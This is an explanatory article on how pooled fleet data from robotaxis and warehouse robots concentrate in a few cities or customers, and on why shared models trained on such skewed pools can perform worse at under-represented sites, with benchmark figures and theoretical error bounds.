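# Skew toward a few cities, sites or customers in pooled fleet training data

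## What is pooled fleet data, and when is it skewed?

Pooled fleet data are recordings from many robots that a company gathers into one training set. The company uses them to train a shared model, which it then sends to every robot in the fleet. Robotaxi operators and firms that run picking arms in warehouses work this way. If one car meets a fallen tree, every car benefits from the recording after the next update. But robots record only where they work. The pool is skewed when most of it comes from a few cities or one big customer, while the model may have to work in many other places.

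Most public evidence on the effects of skew comes from self-driving, where researchers share large datasets. Warehouse operators publish far less, so claims about their robots often rely on inference.

### The fleet loop

A robotaxi's cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) produce more data than the car can transmit. *Data Games* (Akcin, Li and colleagues, 2023) puts one car's output at 20 to 30 gigabytes a second, while a typical 5G network offers about 1.25 gigabytes a second to all its users together. Storing and labelling data also costs money. So a filter on the car selects the small part of the data that reaches the pool.

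*System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a Tesla patent, describes one such filter. If the driving model handles tunnel exits badly, engineers train a small classifier on a hundred or a thousand pictures of tunnel exits and send it to the cars. The classifier scores each image using intermediate output from the driving network, which is already running. The car uploads images that score above a threshold, along with details such as the car's location and whether it is left-hand drive. Further rules can restrict collection to certain locations or to one upload every 30 minutes. People label the uploads, engineers train a new model on the enlarged set, and the cars download it. The patent describes a design and does not prove that Tesla's fleet works exactly this way.

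Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the loop the robotaxi operator uses to learn from its cars' mistakes. An automated critic flags poor driving in the logs. Waymo then generates better alternatives to what the car did, trains on them, tests the new version in simulation and releases it only after a safety check. The cars drive millions of miles a week, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), so software does most of the sorting and labelling.

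Warehouse robots follow the same loop. Amazon's Robin arms lift packages one at a time from a pile on a conveyor belt and set them on small mobile robots. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of about 395,000 picks pooled from hundreds of Robin stations. Each record held a colour image, a depth image, the outcome of the pick, a station code and the type of arm and gripper. Most picks succeed, so the team deliberately oversampled failures, ending with 59,646 failures and 335,226 successes. The model trained on this data predicts whether a pick will succeed, and arms across the fleet use it to rank their options. Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting systems, trained its PRIME-1 model on 20 million images from its American fleet, about 1% of what it had collected. It has typically sent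 out upgraded models about once a month.

The contribution of a city or warehouse to the pool therefore depends on how much the robots work there and which data the filter keeps. A filter can even out the pool or skew it further. A limit of one upload per car every half hour still lets a city with a thousand cars supply up to a hundred times as much as a city with ten. A filter that selects failures will favour places where the model does badly, but only if some robots already work there.

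### Site, share and skew

A site is a place or customer the data come from: a city, a warehouse, or one client's set of warehouses. Its share is the fraction of the pool that comes from it. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of tests for models that meet different data in use than in training, supply a convenient way to write this down. Let P₁, P₂ and so on stand for the kind of data each site produces. Then

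pool = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + … + qₙPₙ

work = r₁P₁ + r₂P₂ + … + rₙPₙ

where the q's are the sites' shares of the pool and the r's are their weights in the work the model must do. Both sets add up to one. A pool is skewed when a few sites hold most of the q's, out of proportion to their r's.

An uneven pool is not in itself a fault. NAVSIM is a public driving benchmark with scenes from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) reports that nearly three quarters of its training scenes come from Las Vegas, but only a third of its test scenes do. The training pool is skewed relative to that test, but it would be quite a good start for a taxi service that operates only in Las Vegas.

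Skew is judged against the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, hours and other conditions in which a system is meant to work. Somebody has to choose that domain. In the scheme of Akcin and colleagues, engineers set a target mix of data, and the robots choose their uploads to bring the pool closer to it. If the engineers change the target, the same pool may fit it better or worse.

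A real mismatch may also reduce accuracy very little. Koh and colleagues trained a model on street images from New York to recognise whether any of nine things, such as buses, bicycles or traffic lights, appeared in a picture. Accuracy was 87.9% on other New York images and 86.9% on images from California. This task is easy, and they suspected that harder ones, such as drawing a box around each object, would show larger differences. A lopsided pool is therefore still a reason to measure the model's performance elsewhere.

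### Unseen, under-represented or unusual

Studies of "new places" often run together situations that call for different remedies.

An unseen site has no data in the pool. Researchers can create one on purpose. For example, Poh and colleagues removed every Pittsburgh scene from NAVSIM's training data and then tested the models in Pittsburgh. Using a model at an unseen site without further training is called zero-shot transfer.

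An under-represented site has a little data in the pool, unlike an unseen site, which has none. Engineers can make scarce recordings count for more in training, but this reweighting can't help a site with no recordings. The difference also affects evaluation. For unseen sites, Koh and colleagues usually take the average error across the new sites. When every site has some data, they look at worst-site performance, the score at the site where the model does worst, because the average can be good even if the model does badly in one city. They acknowledge that the distinction is less clear when a site appears in the pool at a very low frequency.

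Company announcements also blur the distinction between under-represented and unseen cities. The British firm Wayve drove one model through 90 cities in 90 days, and its *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes 62% of them as new to its test fleet. But only 14% of the 90 cities had no data in the pool. Another 47% had sparse recordings from carmakers and other outside fleets, so most of the "new" cities were under-represented rather than unseen.

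The remaining case concerns conditions, such as snow, left-hand traffic or an unfamiliar kind of packaging, which may be rare in the pool however large the share of the site where they occur. A city can supply a million recordings and almost no snow if the cars drove there only in summer. Conversely, a suburb that is missing from the pool may contain only conditions that are common in the training data. Waymo's *Cities, freeways, airports* gives examples of local conditions: snow in New York, human-like mannequins in the Fashion District of Los Angeles, and the "Pittsburgh left", a custom by which the first driver waiting to turn left goes ahead of oncoming traffic when the light changes. In a warehouse, the equivalent might be a long-standing customer that switches from rigid boxes to soft plastic bags.

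A site can be both underrepresented in the data and different from the other sites. Singapore supplies only a small part of NAVSIM's training data, and it is the only one of the four cities where traffic keeps left. If a model drives badly there, you can't tell from the score alone whether it needed more data from Singapore or more left-hand traffic data from anywhere.

### Learning by imitation

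Most of the driving models in these studies learn at least partly by imitation. The training program gives the model a recorded situation, compares the model's output with what the demonstrator did next, and adjusts the model to shrink the difference. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) used a simple version in which the model predicts six points of the car's path over the next three seconds, and the error is the average distance between those points and the recorded ones. When an error like this is averaged over the whole pool, each site influences training in proportion to its share of the data.

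Robots can also supply the demonstrations. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 robot arms that began with human demonstrations and corrections and then learned from the fleet's own work. Operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The shared model learned to imitate the successes, and the failures determined which successes it trained on most. On two arms that had supplied no training data, the success rate on a phone-packaging task rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. However, a new arm is a weaker test than a new site, because its surroundings may be much like those of the old arms.

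Amazon's Robin model uses past outcomes to predict whether a pick will hold, rather than imitating anyone. Skew can still affect its predictions, because they depend on which packages and grippers are in its records.

### Open-loop tests

An open-loop test compares the model's plan with what the recorded driver did, without carrying out the plan. For years, these tests usually used nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 short driving scenes from Boston, where traffic keeps right, and Singapore, where it keeps left. *nuScenes* (2019) reports that the data came from two Renault Zoe electric cars driven through chosen districts of the two cities. This very small fleet is a stand-in for commercial pools, which companies keep private.

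Researchers usually report two numbers on it, L2 error and collision rate. L2 error is the straight-line distance in metres between the planned and the recorded path, commonly over horizons of one, two and three seconds. To compute the collision rate, a program places a box the size of the car at each planned point and checks whether it overlaps a box around a vehicle or pedestrian.

Both L2 error and collision rate can make a model look better than it is. Zhai and colleagues built a planner that used only the car's recent motion and a command to turn or go straight, without cameras or lidar. Its average L2 error was 0.29 metres, against 0.37 for VAD-Base, a strong planner that used cameras. Its collision rate was slightly worse, 0.19% against 0.14%, a difference of two or three of the 4,819 test samples. It did this well mostly because of the roads in the dataset, nuScenes. Li, Yu and colleagues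 (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that nearly three quarters of nuScenes is straight driving, where holding the current speed and direction is usually good enough. When they fed VAD blank images, its plans got only a little worse. A low L2 error in an unfamiliar city is therefore weak evidence that the model can perceive the street there.

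### Closed-loop tests and the NAVSIM score

In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change what its sensors record next. If the car drifts left, the next image shows the road from further left, and the model must recover. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) describes one such test, Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes in a simulator and provides fresh sensor input after each planning step. The drawback is that simulated images still differ from real ones.

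NAVSIM is a compromise. *NAVSIM* (2024) starts from real recordings and discards scenes that a car could handle by simply holding its speed and heading, which leaves about 103,000 samples for training and 12,000 for testing. The model receives real sensor data and returns a plan for the next four seconds. A simulated car follows the plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The program then computes the PDM score, or PDMS, for each scene:

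PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

NC (no collisions) is 0 if the car causes a crash with another road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object. DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road. These two penalties multiply everything in the bracket. There, EP is progress along the route as a fraction of what a reference planner could safely achieve. TTC (time to collision) is 1 if the car keeps a safe margin and 0 otherwise. C is comfort, which depends on acceleration and jerk. Papers usually multiply the result by 100 and average it over all scenes.

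A plan that is safe and comfortable but covers only 80% of the achievable distance scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or about 92 out of 100. The same plan scores 0 if it leaves the road. So when a model's average falls by three points in another city, the average alone does not show whether the model drives slightly worse everywhere or fails completely in about three more scenes per hundred.

Some papers, including *FlowR2A* (2026), call this a closed-loop score. The label has some basis, since a controller corrects the simulated car's steering and speed ten times a second to keep it on the plan. But NAVSIM version 1 queries the planner only once, so the planner never has to deal with the consequences of its own plan. *S2Planner* (2026) states that the score does not measure long drives among traffic that reacts. In the benchmark's own trials, PDMS tracked closed-loop results better than distance from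 the human path did, but those trials used planners that received the true positions of surrounding traffic instead of camera images. Four seconds is also too short to show an error that builds up slowly over a minute of driving on unfamiliar streets.

Version 2 partly closes the loop by making the surrounding traffic reactive and testing the model a second time, on artificial images from positions the car might plausibly have reached. Its extended score, EPDMS, adds penalties for driving in the wrong direction and running traffic lights. In the formula that *SparseDriveV2* (2026) uses, EPDMS also includes lane keeping and another comfort measure in the weighted average.

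## How concentrated are real fleet datasets?

Research datasets come with exact counts, so anyone can work out each city's share. Companies with commercial fleets rarely publish the make-up of their training pools, but they are more open about how far their robots drive, which cities they serve and, sometimes, who pays them. These disclosures are only proxies for shares of the training data, and they sometimes conflict.

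### City shares in NAVSIM and nuScenes

Poh and colleagues counted NAVSIM's scenes by city. Of the 85,109 training scenes, 73.9% come from Las Vegas, 10.8% from Boston, 9.2% from Pittsburgh and 6.1% from Singapore. The test set is much more even, with 33.5% from Las Vegas, 30.7% from Boston, 20.1% from Pittsburgh and 15.8% from Singapore. Singapore therefore has about two and a half times as much weight in the final score as in training.

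The training shares depend on which scenes are included. NAVSIM has about 103,000 training scenes, but the count above leaves out 18,179 of them, a validation set used to check a model during development. Only 26.4% of the validation scenes are from Las Vegas, and 36.4% are from Singapore. With them included, the full training set is about 66% from Las Vegas and 11% from Singapore.

nuScenes covers only two cities, and they supply similar amounts. *CityGen* (2026), a paper on generating artificial street scenes in the style of another city, gives a total of 28,130 training samples, of which 12,435 are from Singapore. That leaves 15,695 for Boston, or 55.8%. Another paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025), puts Boston at roughly 61%, but it counts scenes and divides the dataset differently.

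### The effective number of sites

The largest share is easy to quote, but it hides how the other sites divide what is left. A measure called the effective number of sites takes all of them into account. Square each site's share, add up the squares, and divide one by the total:

N = 1 / (q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ²)

If n sites have equal shares, N equals n. If one site supplies everything, N is 1. For the NAVSIM training set,

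0.739² + 0.108² + 0.092² + 0.061² ≈ 0.570

N ≈ 1 / 0.570 ≈ 1.75

The data come from four cities but are more concentrated than an even split between two. The sum of the squared city shares is the chance that two randomly drawn training scenes come from the same city. Here it is 57%, compared with 25% for four equal shares. The effective number of cities is about 3.7 out of 4 for the NAVSIM test set and about 1.97 out of 2 for the nuScenes training set.

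The effective number of sites depends on what counts as a site. Splitting Las Vegas into ten districts with equal amounts of data would raise NAVSIM's effective number from 1.75 to 12.7, although the recordings would be the same. Comparisons therefore only make sense between pools divided in the same way, such as city by city. The measure also ignores how similar the sites are, so two similar suburbs count as two sites, just as Boston and Singapore do. A low number shows concentration but doesn't prove skew, because the measure uses only each site's share of the pool, not the work the model must do.

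### Waymo's miles and cars

Among commercial operators, Waymo publishes the most useful figures. Its safety page lists its driverless miles in each area. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg's breakdown of the fleet, which gives mostly lower bounds.

| Area | Driverless miles through June 2026 | Share of listed miles | Cars, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 34.0% | more than 500 |
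| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 30.4% | more than 1,200 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 24.7% | more than 900 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 7.8% | more than 300 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 3.2% | more than 200 |
| Nine newer areas | not listed | not listed | about 700 |

The safety data Waymo released in September cover 271.3 million miles in five areas. Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles account for 89% of those miles, and the effective number of areas is about 3.6. Waymo was already serving ten areas by February, according to its *Ready to Ride* (2026), so these figures overstate the concentration a little.

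The areas rank differently by car count. Phoenix has a third of the listed miles but only about 13% of the cars. If each of Herger's "dozens" entries means 50 cars, the effective number of areas is about 5.3 out of 14.

The two rankings differ mainly because miles accumulate over years, while a car count is taken at a single moment. At the end of 2025, Phoenix had 40% of the miles that Waymo listed. Over the next six months, Los Angeles added 29.2 million miles, the Bay Area 28.9 million and Phoenix 23.5 million. The public figures don't show which recordings Waymo trains on. Phoenix may still be the largest site in the pool if Waymo keeps and uses everything it has recorded, but the two Californian areas probably lead if it trains mostly on recent recordings.

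A cumulative pool also changes slowly when a new city joins. A new city that added miles at Austin's rate in the first half of 2026, about 10.3 million in six months, would need almost a year and a half to reach 10% of the total, even if driving stopped in every other city.

Waymo's planned growth could change the totals much faster. DiMauro (2026) reports in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that the company wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, up from about 4,000. The five listed areas added roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At the same mileage per car, a fleet five times as large would drive another 271 million miles in under four months. The mix of cities in the pool would then depend mostly on where Waymo sends the new cars.

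### Wayve's home cities

Wayve says its own fleets collect data in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo. Each outside partner adds only a small amount of data. The company doesn't publish the share of data from each source, so outsiders can't calculate an effective number.

A count of cities doesn't show how much driving conditions differ between them. Wayve's four home areas are in four countries, two with left-hand traffic and two with right-hand traffic, while all 14 of Waymo's areas are in the United States. Waymo also plans to operate in London and Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and more miles in Phoenix won't prepare its model for that change.

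### Customers in warehouse robotics

For warehouse robots, the closest public proxy for dataset concentration is usually customer concentration, the share of a supplier's revenue that comes from its biggest clients. Symbotic, an American maker of automated warehouse systems, is the clearest case because most of its revenue comes from Walmart.

If recordings followed revenue, Symbotic's pool would have a low effective number of customers. Any customer with 80% of a pool keeps that number below 1.6, however many others share the rest. But revenue is a weaker proxy than miles, because a supplier can earn money for building a system before its robots move any cases. Payments also don't show whether the supplier may train on what the robots record, or how much the client's buildings differ from one another.

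Amazon is a simpler case because it runs its robots only in its own warehouses, so its effective number of customers is one. Its effective number of workstations could be in the hundreds, given how many Robin stations supplied the package-picking data. Dependence on one customer matters more for a company like Symbotic, which also sells to other businesses.

### Why the data cluster

Permits determine where a robotaxi company can carry the public, and so how quickly its recordings from a place grow. In mid-August 2026, a regulator approved a large expansion of Waymo's territory in California. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that the area Waymo reports on in its filings then grew from 1,796 census tracts in five counties to 6,298 in 18. The reported area doesn't show where the cars drove.

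The expansion included San Diego. Aere (2026), in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*, reported the final approval there on 21 August, and public rides began on 1 September. The cars had already been collecting experience during months of preparation on local streets, which Waymo describes in *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026). A city can therefore be in the training pool well before its first paying passenger, though probably with a small share of the data.

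Weather may also have shaped the order in which Waymo added cities. It opened Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando together in February 2026. In July, Quartz (2026) listed 11 cities with public service, all in the South or West and none with a long snowy winter. Denver, San Diego and Tampa joined in September, with only dozens of cars in Denver at first. In October, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone could now ride in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. The announcement did not include Denver. This order would fit a plan to master snow before expanding in snowy cities, but local rules and expected demand could also explain part of it.

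Waymo's fleet data contains little snow. *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) mentions tens of thousands of miles in snow, from places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula, alongside more than 100 million autonomous miles overall. Snow was therefore roughly one mile in a thousand, or less. Waymo supplements those miles with closed test tracks and with simulation, which it can run all year. It also sets rules for when its cars may operate in local conditions. If those rules keep the cars parked during blizzards, the fleet will record fewer blizzards even in a snowy city.

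Demand affects which streets the cars record as well as which cities. Waymo notes that its mix of driving largely reflects where its riders want to go. An airport route can add many near-identical trips to the pool while a residential area a mile away adds almost none.

But passengers don't determine where all the driving happens. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider on board. Miles driven with no ride assigned rose 50% in one quarter, while rides fell 3%. Hubbard suggests several possible reasons, including a fleet that grew faster than demand and cars preparing for new territory. An empty car still records the street, so an operator can choose to gather data where few people request rides.

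A contract can exclude a customer's data from the pool, however much work the robots do for that customer. If a grocery chain forbids its robot supplier to train a shared model on recordings from its warehouses, the chain's share of the pool is zero, even if half the supplier's robots work there and half the supplier's revenue comes from the chain. Revenue would then be a very poor guide to each customer's share of the pool.

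**Upload filters** are applied last, and they can outweigh all the factors above. Phoenix has almost 11 times as many listed Waymo miles as Atlanta. If a hypothetical filter kept one clip per thousand miles in Phoenix and ten per thousand in Atlanta, because Atlanta was harder for the model, Phoenix would contribute about 92,000 clips and Atlanta about 86,000.

Engineers also choose which problems to work on. Peterson, a reporter for The Information, described Tesla's efforts to improve its driver-assistance software in places like San Francisco's Sunset District, where a former employee said the team had noticed problems. Working on a known weak spot makes sense, but Tesla sells cars in many countries, and a difficult neighbourhood near a technology hub is more likely to get attention than an equally difficult one far away.

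### Tesla's high-profile drivers

In July 2024, Business Insider reported that Tesla had given priority to data from a few people. According to a summary by Electrek (2024), the Business Insider reporter spoke to more than a dozen current and former employees, all but one of them anonymous. They said Tesla closely scrutinized images and clips from chief executive Elon Musk's cars and gave "VIP" treatment to data from well-known drivers such as YouTubers. The software may therefore have handled those people's usual routes better than other roads. InsideHook's *Tesla’s Self-Driving Prioritizes Elon Musk’s Favorite Routes* quotes a former employee whose impression was that staff were deliberately improving Musk's car to make Autopilot look different from how it really was.

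This is evidence about how staff spent their time. The two summaries don't include the number of clips from these drivers or any measure of how much better the software drove on their routes. If the employees are right, though, counting uploads by city would not have revealed the problem. A labelling team might correct every mistake on one person's commute and check only a small sample from another city. The commute could then have far more influence on the model than its share of the recordings suggests.

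## Why does a shared model do worse where it has little data?

A shared model can score well overall and still do badly at a site that supplies little of the data, because training averages the error over the whole pool.

### The pooled loss

A loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. If Lᵢ is the average loss at site i, and the q's are the sites' shares of the pool, training minimises

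pooled loss = q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + … + qₙLₙ

The company cares about the loss over the work its robots actually do, which uses the work weights instead:

work loss = r₁L₁ + r₂L₂ + … + rₙLₙ

Suppose a site supplies 2% of the pooled data, and the model errs 30% of the time there and 5% of the time everywhere else. The pooled error is 5.5%. Lowering the site's error to 5% would cut the pooled error by half a point, about as much as lowering the error at all the other sites from 5% to 4.5%. But if the site accounts for 20% of the robots' work, their overall error rate in use is 10%.

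The same arithmetic applies at every step of training, because each step adjusts the model using one small batch of recordings. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a Waymo study (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), used batches of 512 driving examples. A site with a 2% share would supply about ten of them, and the other 500 or so would mostly determine how the model changes.

A site's small share of the training data matters only when improving the model at one site makes it worse at another, or when the small site has too few recordings to learn from. If one version of the model were the best possible at every site, training could lower all the losses together.

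### Conflict without a cue

Imagine junctions that look exactly alike in two cities. The right approach speed is 40 km/h in city A, which supplies 90% of the data, and 20 km/h in city B, which supplies 10%. The model sees no difference between them, so it must give one speed, v, for both. With squared loss, training minimises

0.9 (v − 40)² + 0.1 (v − 20)²

The minimum is at the weighted average of the two speeds, 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 38 km/h. The car is then 2 km/h too slow in city A and 18 km/h too fast in city B, but the average absolute error is only 3.6 km/h.

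Adding more recordings in the same proportions would leave the model's prediction at 38 km/h. An even split between the cities would move it to 30 km/h, which is wrong by 10 km/h in both. Training on absolute instead of squared error would give 40 km/h, the speed in most of the recordings. This would lower the average error to 2 km/h but raise the error in city B to 20 km/h.

Some driving models avoid averaging by outputting probabilities. The models that Baniodeh and colleagues trained assign a probability to each of a fixed set of small movements. Such a model could learn that 40 km/h is right nine times in ten and 20 km/h one time in ten, but the car can still drive at only one speed. In the study's closed-loop tests, the planner generated 128 possible paths and chose the one closest on average to all the others, with an adjustment for progress along the route. About 115 of the 128 paths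 would approach our junction at 40 km/h, so the car would drive at that speed in both cities.

The conflict disappears if the model's input contains a cue, such as a speed sign, a map or the name of the city. Left-hand traffic usually provides its own cue, because the input shows which side of the road other cars are using. A local custom like the Pittsburgh left may not, unless something in the input indicates that the car is in Pittsburgh.

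Data pooled from several kinds of robot can contain a similar conflict in the outputs. If one arm's recordings describe movements as joint angles and another's as gripper positions, the same grasp has two different correct answers. *HiMoE-VLA* (2025), a paper on robot models that turn images and instructions into movements, identifies such mismatches as a major source of negative transfer, where data from one source worsen performance on another. Its design handles each kind of output in a separate part of the network.

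### Too few examples

With a cue, the model can give different answers in different cities, but it still has to learn them. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, studied how the number of training examples from each group affects accuracy on that group. They proposed this approximate rule for the error of group g:

error ≈ σ² n_g^(−p) + τ² n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of examples from the group itself, and n is the total from all groups. Only the group's own data can reduce the first term of the error, while data from any group reduces the second. The constants σ and τ set the size of the two terms, p and q set how fast they shrink, and δ is the error that remains however much data is added.

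Take a small site with 1,000 recordings in a pool of 100,000. For illustration, set σ and τ to 1, p and q to ½, and δ to zero. The predicted error at the small site is

1/√1,000 + 1/√100,000 ≈ 3.16% + 0.32% = 3.48%

Doubling the small site's data adds 1,000 recordings and lowers this to 2.55%, while doubling the dominant site's data adds 99,000 and lowers it only to 3.39%. On average, each added recording from the small site lowers it about a thousand times as much as one from the dominant site.

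These constants are invented, and real ones vary a lot. In one experiment, Rolf and colleagues trained a model to tell whether the animal or vehicle in a photograph moves by air or by land, treating animals and vehicles as separate groups. The fitted τ was practically zero for both groups. With the fitted values, the predicted error on animals falls from about 14% to 10% when the number of animal pictures goes from 1,000 to 2,000, but adding vehicle pictures doesn't change it. In contrast, when the task was to predict star ratings from book reviews, the total number of reviews mattered more than the number from the same genre, presumably because readers praise and complain in much the same words across genres.

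Driving probably involves both skills that transfer between cities and skills that need local data. Keeping a safe distance from the car ahead is much the same in Phoenix and Atlanta, but a model may need local recordings to handle an unusual junction layout. Baniodeh and colleagues found that driving loss falls predictably as models and datasets grow together. Their formula includes the total number of examples but not the number from each city, and they leave the effect of the geographic mix to later work.

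The rule also implies that giving a site data in proportion to its share of the work can be too little. Suppose a site accounts for 10% of the work, the constants are the same at every site, and p is ½. The average error over all the work is then lowest when about 19% of the data comes from that site. An extra recording reduces error most where there are few recordings, and this outweighs the site's smaller contribution to the average.

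Planning data collection with this formula would be risky, however. In a trial with book reviews, Rolf and colleagues fitted it to ten pilot samples and used each fit to choose the mix for a new set of 40,000 reviews. The recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, also found such fits unstable and fitted straight lines instead. The formula's distinction between errors that data from any source can reduce and errors that need local data is still useful.

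### Limited capacity

A model can store only a limited amount because it has a fixed number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that this limit can severely reduce what a model learns from a small source. They trained language models on web text mixed with invented biographies, then tested whether the models could complete facts such as a person's birthplace or employer. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up 10% to 25% of the mix. Recall began to rise steadily only above 30%.

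Longer training barely helped. At a 20% share, recall was still close to zero after the 70-million-parameter model had seen each biography about 3,000 times, so a lack of examples can't explain the failure.

One explanation compares training to packing a knapsack. The model has limited capacity, and the pooled loss is lowest when each bit of capacity is used where it reduces the loss most. A rare fact contributes little to the pooled loss, so the model learns it only after the patterns in the web text that reduce the loss more. A larger model has room for rarer facts. In the measurements, doubling the model's size cut the frequency at which a fact had to appear for the model to learn it by slightly more than half.

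Invented biographies are an extreme case, because nothing in the web text helps a model learn them. Two cities have far more in common. Translation may be a closer comparison, since languages also share a good deal. *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues, 2022) compared shared models with models trained on a single language pair, which supplied 15 million of the shared models' 75 million training examples, or 20%. On that pair, shared models with 11 million and 44 million parameters did much worse. At 176 million the harm was gone, and at 705 million the shared model did clearly better. In another test, the largest model reduced its loss by over 10% on a language pair with a share of only about 3%. Pooling can therefore hurt or help a source with the same small share of the data, depending on the size of the model.

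The robot evidence is less clear. Patil, Belt and colleagues (2025), in *Using Temperature Sampling to Effectively Train Robot Learning Policies on Imbalanced Datasets*, argue that common actions take up a model's capacity, leaving less for rare ones. They trained models for a simulated robot arm on 3,000 demonstrations for each of seven pick-and-place tasks and 50 for each of the other tasks. When they sampled each task in proportion to its share of the data, their smallest model, with 3.1 million parameters, failed to generalise to any of the tasks. Crowding out does not fully explain this result, because the model should still have managed the common tasks.

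Model capacity could matter in cars, where the model must respond quickly on the onboard computer. Baniodeh and colleagues found that, for a given amount of training computation, the size that gave a driving model the lowest average loss was about 50 times smaller than the best size for a language model. They suspect this is partly because ordinary driving, such as going straight, dominates the data. A model of that size could still be too small to learn the peculiarities of a city that supplies 2% of the data.

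### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer well at the dominant site but fails elsewhere. Suppose a warehouse robot must decide whether a parcel is a soft bag. At the main customer, shiny parcels are nearly always bags, so judging by shine is right 99% of the time. At a small customer with 2% of the data, judging by shine is right only half the time. Surface sag is harder to see in the images, but judging by it is right 97% of the time at both customers.

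If the model relies on only one of these features, it does better with shine, which gives an accuracy over the pool of 0.98 × 99% + 0.02 × 50%, or about 98%, compared with 97% for sagging. Sagging becomes the better choice only when the small customer's share passes about 4%. Unlike the two junctions, the parcels do have a cue that works everywhere, but the model scores higher without it.

Rolf and colleagues came across what may be a real case in a collection of skin images from several medical studies. The task was to tell malignant growths from harmless ones. One study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and every one of them was harmless. When the researchers left SONIC out of training, the score on the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905. (The score is the chance that the model ranks a random malignant image above a random harmless one.)

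Any visible trace of the SONIC study would have let the model label a growth harmless without examining it. The researchers didn't test for this, and suggest that the studies' different rates of malignancy may be part of the explanation. Whatever the cause, the result conflicts with their formula, in which extra data from another group can never raise the error.

Experiments on robot arms, which the section on warehouses covers, test for shortcuts more directly.

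### A limit on error at a new site

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a general limit on how badly a model trained at one site can do at another. Call the training site S, the new site T and the model h. Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

where ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the model's error rates at the two sites.

The term d, which the paper writes as d_HΔH, measures how different the inputs at the two sites are for models of this type. Any two such models disagree with each other at some rate at S and at some rate at T, and d is twice the largest gap between those rates that any pair can produce. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors at S and T that any single model of this type can achieve.

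The proof compares h with the joint model that achieves λ. If both do well at S, they must mostly agree there. Because d limits how much more often they can disagree at T, h makes at most a few more errors there than the joint model does.

If the error at the training site is 2%, half of d is 10 points and λ is 3%, the error at the new site is at most 15%. For the two identical junctions, we can treat the choice of speed as a yes-or-no question about whether the car should slow to 20 km/h. The inputs are the same in both cities, so d is zero. But every answer that is right in city A is wrong in city B, so λ is 100%. The bound therefore allows a model that is perfect in A to be wrong every time in B, which is what happens in this example.

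A related result in the paper brings in the shares. Suppose T has a share α of the pool and S has the rest. The model's pooled error then differs from its error at T by at most

(1 − α) × (½ d + λ)

With the same numbers, the pooled error can differ from the small site's error by up to 12.7 points when α is 2%, but by at most 6.5 points when α is 50%.

These results have limits of their own:

- They give a ceiling, which may be far above the actual error. With very flexible models, d can be so large that the ceiling passes 100% and tells engineers nothing.
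- Engineers can estimate d from unlabelled recordings, but λ depends on the right answers at the new site, which they may not have.
- The theorem covers yes-or-no decisions on independent examples. On the road, one small mistake can lead the car into situations that the pool doesn't contain.

### When skew is harmless

Skew need not hurt the model if the same sensor input calls for the same action at every site and the model is flexible enough to give the right answer for every input. A model that gives those answers minimises the loss at each site, so it also minimises the pooled loss, whatever share of the data each site contributes.

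Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, made the initial analysis of this case. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof for models that output probabilities. Let θ stand for any setting of the model's parameters and θ* for the setting that matches reality. For every input x,

expected loss of θ at x − expected loss of θ* at x = KL ≥ 0

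KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is never negative. Since θ* is at least as good for every input, it is also at least as good for any mixture of inputs, whether mostly from Phoenix or mostly from Atlanta.

If every junction in city B had a 20 km/h sign, the speed example would meet the first condition. A flexible model could learn to drive at 20 km/h where there is a sign and 40 km/h where there isn't. That rule would be the best one whether city B supplied 10% of the data or 1%.

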